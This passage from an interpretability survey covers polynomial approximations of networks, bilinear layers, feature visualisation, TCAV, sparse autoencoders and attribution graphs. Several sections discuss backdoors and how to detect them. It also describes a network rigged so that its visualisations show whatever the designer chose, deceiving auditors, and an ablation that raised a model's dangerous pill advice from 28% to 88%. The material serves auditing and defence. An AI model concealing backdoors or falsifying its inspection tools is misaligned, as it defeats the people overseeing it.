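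Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *NN2Poly*, compute a polynomial from a trained network's weights. They replace each unit's activation function with its Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near one point. For tanh, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU, the expansion around 0 begins

tanh(z) ≈ z − z³/3.

Suppose a unit in the first layer computes tanh(0.5x1 + 0.5x2). Its polynomial is

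0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − (x1 + x2)³/24.

Each unit in the second layer takes a weighted sum of these polynomials, which is also a polynomial, and applies tanh to it. Expanding tanh again gives a new polynomial in the original features, and the method repeats this layer by layer up to the output.

Each hidden layer multiplies the polynomial's order by the order of the expansion used there. With third-order expansions, a network with four hidden layers becomes a polynomial of order 3⁴ = 81. Morala and colleagues therefore discard all terms above a chosen order, usually 2 or 3. Even so, a polynomial in 54 features has 1,540 terms at order 2 and 29,260 at order 3.

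The expansion is also accurate only near 0. At z = 1, the formula above gives 0.67 and tanh is 0.76, but at z = 2 it gives −0.67 and tanh is 0.96. To keep z small, Morala and colleagues scale the inputs to lie between −1 and 1 and constrain the absolute values of the weights entering each hidden unit to add up to 1 during training. With tanh units, z then stays between −1 and 1 at every hidden layer.

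They tested this on data generated from 4x1 − 3x2x3 plus noise. The polynomial closely matched a network trained with the constraint, but not one trained without it. Across ten constrained networks, the two largest coefficients belonged to the correct terms, x1 and x2x3. However, the constraint slowed learning, and constrained networks with two other activation functions had trouble learning their data at all. The method can't handle the running example because ReLU bends at 0 and so has no Taylor expansion there.

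On real data, Morala and colleagues trained a network to predict which of seven types of forest grows on a plot of land. It was right 72% of the time. A polynomial with no powers or products, which is a linear model for each type, predicted the same type as the network in 99.3% of test cases. Adding second-order terms made almost no difference, and adding third-order terms lowered the agreement to 95.3%. They attribute the drop to the expansion's error, which grows faster at higher orders once z leaves the range where the expansion is accurate.

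A linear formula can match a network this well only if the network's decisions are nearly linear, and the constraint may be part of the reason they are. The formula still helped find a fault in the network. It gave elevation a negative coefficient for aspen, although aspen grows on high plains and mountains, and the network turned out never to predict aspen.

NN2Poly describes the network itself and needs data only to scale the features. But it works reliably only for networks trained to suit it.

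### Polynomials fitted over a distribution

Belrose and Rigg's method works on ordinary networks with one hidden layer, including ReLU networks. It finds the polynomial that approximates the network with the smallest mean squared error over an assumed bell-shaped distribution of inputs, rather than matching each unit near a single point.

In the linear case, the best slopes depend on how the network's output varies with each feature. Let y be the weighted sum that enters a hidden unit. For bell-shaped inputs, a result called Stein's lemma gives

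Cov(φ(y), xⱼ) = Cov(y, xⱼ) × (average slope of φ at y).

The average slope of a ReLU is the probability that the unit is on, which follows from the weights and the distribution's mean and spread. Putting the units together, the best slopes are

W2 D̄ W1,

where D̄ is a table with these probabilities on its diagonal. This is the formula for a single linear region, except that each unit's 1 or 0 becomes the probability that the unit is on.

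For the running example, whose mean gradient is 0, the best linear approximation is a constant. Adding squares and products helps a great deal. If both inputs are uniform, and u1 and u2 are the inputs minus 1/2, the best quadratic is

1/6 + u1² + u2² − 2.4u1u2.

It explains 92% of the variance, compared with 20% for the best sum of separate effects. We can also write it as

1/6 + 1.1(u1 − u2)² − 0.1(u1 + u2)².

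Nearly all of its variation comes from the difference between the inputs, which is the fact that averages and importance scores failed to show.

The quadratic is less reliable in its details. At (0.5, 0.5) it gives 1/6, where the network gives 0. Because it replaces the network's sharp V with a smooth curve, a reader would not learn from it that equal inputs always give 0. Outside the square it can be far off. At (0, 3) it gives about 9.7, where the network gives 3. The fit also depends on the assumed input distribution. For independent, normally distributed inputs with the same mean and spread, the best quadratic has different coefficients and explains 88% of the variance.

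Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits. A quadratic function explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. They measured this on artificial inputs drawn from normal distributions that matched the mean and spread of each digit's images, so the figure doesn't directly measure how well the quadratic fits the network on real images. But people find such artificial digits hard to tell from real ones.

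The calculation was also only partly in closed form. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 squares and pairwise products, and the exact solution would need a table of about 95 billion numbers. Belrose and Rigg therefore solved the problem for independent pixels, where most of the table is zero, and then adjusted the coefficients by training on the artificial digits. They consider order 2 the practical limit for large networks.

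They also repeated the fit at different stages of training. Between about 500 and 1,000 steps, the linear approximation became much worse while the quadratic one stayed about as good. The network seems to have learned a nearly linear function first and added interactions between pixels later.

Belrose and Rigg tested whether the approximations reflect what the network uses by altering its input images. The linear approximation has ten outputs, one per digit, so it depends on only ten directions in the 784-dimensional space of images. Removing the four most important directions from every image lowered the original network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten lowered it to about chance, although people could still read the digits.

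The attack confirms that the network relies on these directions. It is weaker evidence that the approximation captures anything specific to this network, because removing the directions that best separate the digits might also damage many other digit classifiers.

This method describes the original network without special training, and it needs only summary statistics of the data. But it minimises average error, and a backdoor that responds to a rare pattern may have almost no effect on that average, so the polynomial can leave the backdoor out.

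### Layers that are already quadratic

Pearce and colleagues avoid the approximation by training networks with bilinear layers, which are quadratic from the start. Each hidden unit a in such a layer multiplies two weighted sums:

gₐ(x) = (Σᵢ wₐᵢxᵢ)(Σⱼ vₐⱼxⱼ).

Multiplying this out gives a coefficient of wₐᵢvₐⱼ for each product xᵢxⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are equal, we can average their two coefficients:

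bₐᵢⱼ = ½(wₐᵢvₐⱼ + wₐⱼvₐᵢ).

These numbers form a third-order tensor, which is a table with three indices, one for the unit and two for the pair of features. If an output gives unit a the weight pₐ, then

output = Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, where Qᵢⱼ = Σₐ pₐbₐᵢⱼ.

The table Q describes this output exactly, but it has an entry for every pair of features. Because Q is symmetric, linear algebra gives a more readable form:

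output = Σₖ λₖ(eₖ · x)².

Each eigenvector eₖ is a pattern with one number per feature, and eₖ · x measures how well the input matches it. The eigenvalue λₖ sets how strongly a match raises or lowers the output. The formula has no products between different patterns, so a reader can consider them one at a time and ignore those with small eigenvalues.

A single bilinear unit with both sets of weights equal to (1, −1) computes (x1 − x2)², the squared distance between its inputs. Its Q has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its only nonzero eigenvalue is 2, for the pattern (1, −1)/√2, so we can tell from the weights alone that only the difference matters. A bilinear layer can't reproduce the bend in the distance itself, |x1 − x2|, so this is a different network that does a similar job. Belrose and Rigg use the same decomposition on their quadratics, and for the quadratic above it gives eigenvalues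 of 2.2 and −0.2.

Pearce and colleagues trained small bilinear networks to classify handwritten digits, with about 98% accuracy. For each digit, only a few eigenvalues were large, and the corresponding patterns mostly looked like strokes. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns detected the top horizontal stroke in different positions. Keeping only a few patterns per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Networks trained from different starting points had similar top patterns, which is encouraging given how much extracted trees can vary.

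Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, in which a classifier had to decide whether an image resembled a particular target image or its negative. The strongest eigenvector recovered the target. Other researchers had already solved this puzzle for the original network, but they needed the dataset and a hint. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Pearce and colleagues had to train their own bilinear network for the task.

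The patterns can also reveal faults. In networks trained without added noise, some patterns concentrated on pixels near the edge of the image that are rarely active in the data. Pearce and colleagues used those pixels to build masks that made the network misread digits, without running the network or training anything. The masks worked better than random rearrangements of the same values. The researchers predicted a weakness from the weights and then confirmed it, which is good evidence that the patterns affect the network's behaviour.

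### Small language models

In a language model, the inputs and outputs of a middle layer have no obvious meaning, so Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features on both sides of a bilinear layer. For example, in a model with 33 million parameters trained on simple stories, they found a feature that promotes positive words such as "good" or "safe" after a negation, as in "it was not safe". This feature became active when a negation appeared together with features that would otherwise promote negative words. The two strongest eigenvectors approximated the feature's activity fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the feature was active.

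They chose this example because it was clear, but they also measured many features in three models with up to 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, the correlation between a single eigenvector and the feature's activity averaged about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features.

These results depend on a dataset as well as the model's weights. The description of how a layer combines features comes from the weights, but the features come from an autoencoder trained on data. When Pearce and colleagues trained one autoencoder 16 times as long as another, the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's other quality measures changed only slightly.

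### What bilinear layers cost

Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU, a type of layer common in current language models. With the same amount of data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.321 for the SwiGLU model, which needed 6% less training to match the bilinear model. With the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

A bigger obstacle is that most existing models don't use bilinear layers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that layers with a nonlinear gate are still the default, and concludes that anyone who wants a bilinear model has to train it from scratch. It may also be possible to convert an existing model. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinearity from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, while continuing to train it. Its final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a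 copy given the same extra training without the change. But the converted model is a new network, and its weights may not show how the original worked.

### What happens with more layers?

A second bilinear layer squares the output of the first, so the order of the polynomial doubles with each layer. With 256 internal features, three layers give a polynomial of order 8, which can have about 500 trillion coefficients for each output.

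Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, keep the layers separate and find the most important directions between them, taking the whole network into account. Their bilinear networks, with one to four layers, were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks at recognising house numbers in photographs. The researchers could remove about 70% of the three-layer bilinear network's internal dimensions without losing accuracy.

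They could also trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, which produced recognisable digits. This worked because the first two layers were almost linear. About 90% of their strength came from multiplying features by a constant instead of by each other. Dooms and colleagues warn that deeper networks may have complicated interactions across layers, and the early layers of a larger model may not be so close to linear.

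Some questions can be answered without writing out the polynomial. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compare two bilinear networks by working through their weights layer by layer. Their similarity score is 1 only if the two networks' outputs are proportional for every possible input. They used it to track a network as it learned a backdoor that made it classify any house number as 9 when the image contained a small black diamond. Comparisons on images without the diamond missed the change, but the new score detected it and located it in the output for 9.

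This test needs no dataset, and it would catch differences that appear only outside the usual range of inputs. But it requires a trusted version of the network to compare against, and it gives a score instead of a description.

### Training a readable model from the start

Another option is to design the whole network to be readable. A neural additive model, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021, has the form f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), where each fᵢ is a small network with one input. Plots of the fᵢ describe the model exactly, so an auditor can inspect the same model that makes the decisions. But the model can't represent interactions between features, which account for 80% of the variance in the running example. Adding a term for each pair of features would help, but 20 features already have 190 pairs. Bastani and colleagues note that using a readable model often means giving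 up some accuracy. That may be worthwhile for a credit application with a few meaningful features, but it is much less attractive for images, where a single pixel means little on its own. An additive model also can't explain a network that is already trained and in use.

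## Can a network be described by the concepts and patterns it has learned?

A formula or tree is only as readable as the features it uses. Income means the same thing on every credit application, so "the score rises with income" makes sense as a general statement. The pixel in row 100, column 100 has no such fixed meaning. It may show a zebra in one photograph and the sky in the next, and the same zebra falls on different pixels if the camera moves. Averaging that pixel's attributions over thousands of photographs mostly shows how often something important lies near that spot. Text has a similar problem because a language model reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a token such as "bank" means different things in different sentences.

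People would rather ask about concepts like stripes or faces than about pixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of asking whether the "human" concept mattered to a prediction, a question that can't be answered from pixel scores. No input feature corresponds to such a concept, but something in the network's hidden layers might.

### Feature visualisation

A hidden unit in an image network usually means a channel, which applies the same detector at every position. It can therefore respond to a stripe wherever the stripe lies. Feature visualisation tries to show what a unit detects by finding the input that activates it most. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the problem as

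x* = argmax a(x),

where a(x) is the unit's activation, the number it outputs for the image x. The usual method starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the activation:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x.

The number η sets the size of each step. The weights stay fixed throughout, and only the image changes.

If the unit is the output of the running example, |x1 − x2|, this procedure climbs from (0.6, 0.5) to (1, 0), but from (0.5, 0.6) to (0, 1). Someone who saw only the first result would think the unit responds when x1 is large and x2 is small. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which studies the image classifier GoogLeNet (also known as Inception V1), recommends producing several images at once, with a reward for differences between them. One unit that seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads turned out to respond mostly to fur texture, and even to a spoon with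 a similar colour and texture.

On real networks, the plain procedure produces noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing. Researchers therefore maximise

a(x) − λR(x),

where R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its strength. A simple choice for R penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also discourages real edges. Another approach shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The most realistic images come from a second model that has learned what photographs look like. But then it is hard to tell which parts of the image come from the unit and which from the second model. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises a similar concern about hand-designed regularisers, which may introduce biases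 from outside the network.

### Do the images help people predict what a unit does?

An alternative is to find the photographs in a dataset that activate the unit most. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared such photographs with synthetic images. Participants saw example images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs; chance was 50%. They were also faster and more confident with photographs.

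Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, found that any advantage of synthetic images over photographs in helping people predict what activates a unit was too small to detect. Supporters of feature visualisation could argue that synthetic images should help more, because an optimised image should contain only what matters to the unit. Photographs may not show whether a unit detects dogs' eyes or dogs' faces, for example, because the two usually appear together. In the experiment, people saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. Accuracy was about 68% with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with photographs and other kinds of example, and 60% with no examples.

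*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first kind of test on nine image networks, and photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for all of them. The test photographs were those that activated each unit most and least. For two of the networks, the researchers made the test slightly harder by using photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic examples and dropped sharply with natural ones, so people had learned what triggers a unit's strongest responses but much less about its ordinary behaviour.

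Even the scores on the easier tests are probably too high. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the most activating example photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another. They could also see the least activating photographs and use them to rule out the wrong answer. This inflates the absolute scores more than it distorts the comparison between synthetic and natural examples, since people could rule out answers in both conditions.

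### Does the network treat the images like photographs?

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested the pictures without relying on human judgement, since people may be bad at reading even accurate ones. It compared the activations caused by a synthetic image of each class in an ordinary Inception V1 with those caused by real photographs of the class, layer by layer. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for cat photographs differed from those for the synthetic cat about as much as from those for photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, but the middle layers supposedly detect parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should share those parts with real cats.

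They also showed that someone could deliberately falsify the pictures. They added a small classifier that tells photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy, and used it as a switch. The altered unit passes on its original response for a photograph and another unit's response for a synthetic image. Feature visualisation then shows whatever the designer chose, such as the Mona Lisa. Altering the whole last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An auditor who receives a network from a company therefore can't rely on these pictures.

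A mathematical result explains why better regularisers won't fully solve the problem. Suppose a user knows where a function reaches its maximum and minimum, and its values there. Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no other way of using this information can guarantee a smaller error. Even linear functions can cause trouble. On the square, both

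0.9x1 + 0.1x2 and 0.1x1 + 0.9x2

have a maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0). At (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

This is a worst-case result, like the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about attribution, and many pictures may still be informative. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, which seems right. Unlike photographs from a dataset, synthetic images can also reveal a pattern that the dataset doesn't contain. Akhtar and Jalwana's images, for example, contained traces of backdoor triggers.

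A unit may not represent any single concept. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit that responds to cats' faces, foxes and the bodies of cars. A concept may instead correspond to a direction in the layer, a particular combination of many units' activations.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

Examples can locate the direction of a concept the user already has in mind. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To study stripes, the user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs the network on all of them, and records the activations in one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface, and the concept activation vector v is the vector of length 1 perpendicular to this surface,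 pointing towards the striped side.

Let f(x) be the layer's activations for picture x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for "zebra" before its conversion into a probability. The directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

measures how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move a little in the direction of stripes. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive:

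TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures).

For a small example, take a layer with two units. Suppose that random pictures have activations centred on (1, 1) and striped pictures have activations centred on (5, 4), with the same spread in every direction. The best boundary is perpendicular to the line between the two centres, so v points along (4, 3), which is (0.8, 0.6) at length 1. Four zebra pictures might then give:

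| Zebra picture | Slopes of the zebra score in the two units | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| 4 | (−5, 0) | −4.0 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.75, even though their average is −0.1. The score uses only the signs, so the large negative derivative for the last picture counts no more than the others. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that takes size into account.

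The score is therefore another summary of single-input explanations. Each S(x) is a gradient at one picture, measured along a concept instead of a pixel, and positive and negative values can cancel out in the score, as they do in the averages discussed earlier. In the running example, if the two inputs are the layer and "x1 is high" is the concept, then v = (1, 0). The derivative is positive on half of the square, so the score is 0.5. The output depends on x1 everywhere, but a meaningless concept would also score 0.5, as the next test shows.

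### Random concepts and the zebra's stripes

A linear classifier will find some direction even if the "concept" is a random pile of pictures. If the comparison pictures are random too, swapping the two sets reverses v and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1. Scores for random concepts therefore average 0.5, though a single one can be far from it. Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with a new set of random comparison pictures each time. They then use a t-test, corrected for testing several hypotheses, to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. As with the p-values in the φ-table, the size of the score matters as well as its significance.

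They applied the method to GoogLeNet and a later version of it. For zebras, they compared the concepts "striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged". In one layer, "dotted" scored high but failed the significance test. Among the results that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept. The method also linked red to fire engines and, with only 30 pictures per concept, arms to dumbbells. It also showed that the networks associated aprons with women.

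The strongest evidence comes from an experiment where the right answer was approximately known. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, which were wrong at a different rate for each network. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied on the pictures or the captions. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. They also showed 50 people Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad saliency maps from two of the networks. These people got the right answer only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

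The scores can help to find a fault in a network. One network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of moderate disease. A doctor said she would like the network to give these aneurysms less weight for that grade.

The user's examples may contain more than the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because chief executives wear suits. A high score may therefore reflect something that often accompanies the concept. The score also depends on which pictures represent the class, so TCAV is a dataset-based method. Its biggest limitation is that users can test only the concepts they think of. For example, nobody would have tested "copyright tag" on the horse classifier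 without already suspecting that the tag affected its predictions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without a list of concepts. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, which proposes that a layer represents many more features than it has units. This is possible if only a few features are active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. Let a be the list of a layer's activations. An encoder turns it into a longer list of feature strengths,

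z = ReLU(Ea + c),

and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from them:

â = z1d1 + z2d2 + … + zmdm + b.

Each dⱼ is a direction in the layer. Training adjusts the table E, the directions and the constants b and c to minimise the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ(z1 + z2 + … + zm).

The first term is the rebuilding error, and the second penalises many active features. For example, suppose a layer has two units and three directions, d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and d3 = (−0.5, −0.87). The activations (2, 0) equal both 2d1 and 3d1 + d2 + d3. Both versions rebuild the activations exactly, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the version with one feature. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each input.

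The autoencoder doesn't name its features, so researchers collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and look for what they have in common. A language model often writes the feature's description, and a test then measures how well the description predicts which other inputs activate the feature. Early work on small language models found features for DNA sequences and legal terms.

Labels based on the strongest examples may not describe weaker responses, a weakness they share with the photographs in the human studies. People can also be confident in labels that are wrong. Colin and colleagues asked people to look at examples of a feature from one of six image networks, then click where it would be active in a new picture. On a scale where chance is 50, people scored 86 for a network trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, a more general network of similar size. Yet when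 people described the features in words, they were most confident about those from DINOv2. Features that were active in a small, well-defined part of the picture were easier to understand.

### Do autoencoders find all the features?

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. As in real networks, some features were common and others rare. They trained four types of autoencoder with the correct number of features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, so an autoencoder can reconstruct most of a layer's activity and still have no feature for something as rare as a backdoor's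 trigger.

A second experiment, on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, prevented parts of the autoencoders from learning. One version kept each direction close to its random starting point. The restricted versions did about as well as the fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted the features' activity, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to make targeted changes to the model's behaviour. A high score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. The experiment doesn't show that trained features are meaningless, because directions that stay near a random starting point can still learn something, and with more than 70,000 of them some will be useful by luck.

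A network may not have one correct list of features. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), larger autoencoders find some features that smaller ones miss, and a second autoencoder can split existing features into simpler parts. The paper concludes that the number of features is a subjective choice.

### Do they find the same features twice?

If the features belong to the network, a second autoencoder trained from a different random starting point should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of about 131,000 features.

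Later results are more encouraging for smaller autoencoders. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on a layer of the older language model GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. Removing a set of stable features harmed the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned surface details such as word fragments, while stable features more often concerned phrases and broader meanings.

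As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. For example, one autoencoder may describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). None of the directions match, but both pairs span the same plane. In such cases, a description of the plane is more reliable than a label for any one direction.

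Stability also depends on how many features the autoencoder allows to be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active, about 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. Researchers can estimate which features are stable from a single training run, using statistics that ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

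A description of a network should give priority to features that reappear when the autoencoder is trained again from a different starting point. Such features are not accidents of one starting point, though their reappearance doesn't prove that the network uses them.

### From features to outputs

A network can represent a concept without using it. A linear classifier may separate striped pictures from others by their activations even if the later layers don't use that difference. TCAV measures whether the output responds to a small change in the activations along the direction that separates the two groups. Researchers can also remove a sparse autoencoder's feature and see whether the predictions change.

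Even a complete list of the features that matter would leave out how they combine. In the running example, we can label both hidden units perfectly. The first measures how far x1 exceeds x2, and the second measures how far x2 exceeds x1. A network that adds them outputs the distance |x1 − x2|, while a network that subtracts the second from the first outputs x1 − x2. Both networks have the same labeled features, and both features affect the output in each, but the networks compute different functions. Similarly, a high score for stripes doesn't show whether stripes alone are enough for "zebra" or matter only when the animal is shaped like a horse. To find out, researchers have to trace the connections between features, as they do in attribution graphs, which usually cover one prompt at a time.

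## Can the inner workings of language models be described without reference to particular prompts?

Researchers who have labelled the features inside a language model can trace how those features combine on one prompt, or look for connections that hold on every prompt. The first approach corresponds to A(f, x) and the second to G(f). Here too, the single-input methods are more developed.

Most language models are transformers. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds something to it. MLP layers have the form W2 φ(W1x + b1) + b2 and treat each token separately. Attention layers move information between tokens. They calculate how much to copy from each earlier token to the current one, and these proportions, called the attention pattern, depend on the text.

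### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a way to map how a model arrived at one output. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate the MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. They then substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers, which gives a replacement model built from features that people can label.

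The replacement is far from perfect. For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out easy prompts, where the original was at least 80% confident.) The researchers therefore correct the replacement for one prompt at a time:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, along with the factors it uses to rescale the residual stream.
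2. They freeze both at the recorded values.
3. They add the transcoder's errors on this prompt back in as constants.

The corrected model gives exactly the original outputs on that prompt. Freezing also makes the input to each feature a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The contribution from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the weight of all the direct paths between them. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph.

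The weight w(s→t) includes the frozen attention pattern, so it applies to only one prompt. Suppose a feature on an earlier token has an activity of 2, and the path from it to a later feature has a weight of 0.5 before attention. If the later token gives that earlier token 60% of its attention, the edge is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. On another prompt the share might be 10%, making the edge 0.1. An exact formula from OpenBox holds throughout a linear region, but attention shares change continuously, so even a slightly different prompt needs a new graph.

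In one example, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and then to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other features respond when the text is inside an acronym. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. The method freezes the attention patterns, so the graph shows what information moved between words but can't explain why the model attended where it did.

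The graphs are also large, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour, but can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The corrected model matches the original's outputs but may compute them differently. To check, the researchers changed the activity of selected features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The results mostly agreed in direction, with some deviations.

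In a companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The method therefore works on models that people use, although it analyzes one prompt at a time.

### Grouping the graphs of many prompts

One way to get beyond a single prompt is to draw many graphs and combine them, as SpRAy does with heat maps. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own MLP units instead of transcoder features. For each unit in a graph, they computed how much each input token contributed to the unit's activity and how much the unit contributed to each likely next token.

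Two units belong together if both lists are similar. If a is the similarity of the input lists and b is that of the output lists, with negative values set to 0, the combined similarity on one prompt is

2ab/(a + b).

Two units that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions have a similarity of 0, whereas a simple average could group them together. This avoids a weakness of Global Attribution Mapping, which discards the signs. The method averages these similarities over all the prompts where both units appear, clusters the units, and has a language model describe each cluster. Another language model then predicts the cluster's scores from the description alone.

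The researchers tested this on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When they switched off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off a cluster for capital cities made "Texas" the top answer. The model seems to find the state first and then its capital, as people had already concluded from studying the graphs by hand. The researchers also compared the automatic descriptions with an expert's, using groups of units that people had already chosen. The automatic descriptions predicted input scores about as well as the expert's (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and output scores better (0.81 and 0.65).

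A second experiment combined the graphs of about 150 variants of a prompt that sometimes led the model to give dangerous advice about pills. The original prompt produced such advice 28% of the time. Switching off one cluster, which responded to the word "pills" and steered the model towards safe answers, raised the rate to 88% but also made about a fifth of the answers incoherent.

These clusters describe more than one prompt, and the interventions confirm that they affect the output. But the researchers chose a family of similar prompts, so a unit may play a different role outside questions about capitals. Like those of Ameisen and colleagues, the graphs also leave out how the model computes its attention patterns. The automation saves a great deal of labour, but it still produces dataset-based descriptions.

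### Virtual weights and interference

A more direct approach is to read the connections from the weights. If one feature writes to the residual stream in the direction d(s) and another reads from it in the direction e(t), the direct connection between them is

w(s→t) = e(t) · d(s).

This number is called a virtual weight because it is calculated from the model's stored weights rather than stored itself. It doesn't depend on any prompt, so a complete table of virtual weights might provide the sample-agnostic description that attribution graphs don't. Ameisen and colleagues used virtual weights to work out how a model adds small numbers, but in general they found these weights harder to interpret than the graphs.

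The trouble comes from superposition. For example, a layer with two units might represent three features along the directions from the discussion of sparse autoencoders, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the network only has to pass each feature on unchanged, it reads each one along the direction in which it wrote it. Each feature then has a virtual weight of 1 to itself, which is correct, and about −0.5 to each of the other two. Someone reading the table would conclude that the features suppress one another, although the task doesn't require this. The −0.5s arise only because three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular to one another.

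Such connections are called interference weights. In this example they are harmless when only one feature is active, since a final ReLU sets the negative outputs for the other two to 0. If two features are active at strength 1, each comes out as 0.5 instead of 1. This error does little harm if the features rarely occur together.

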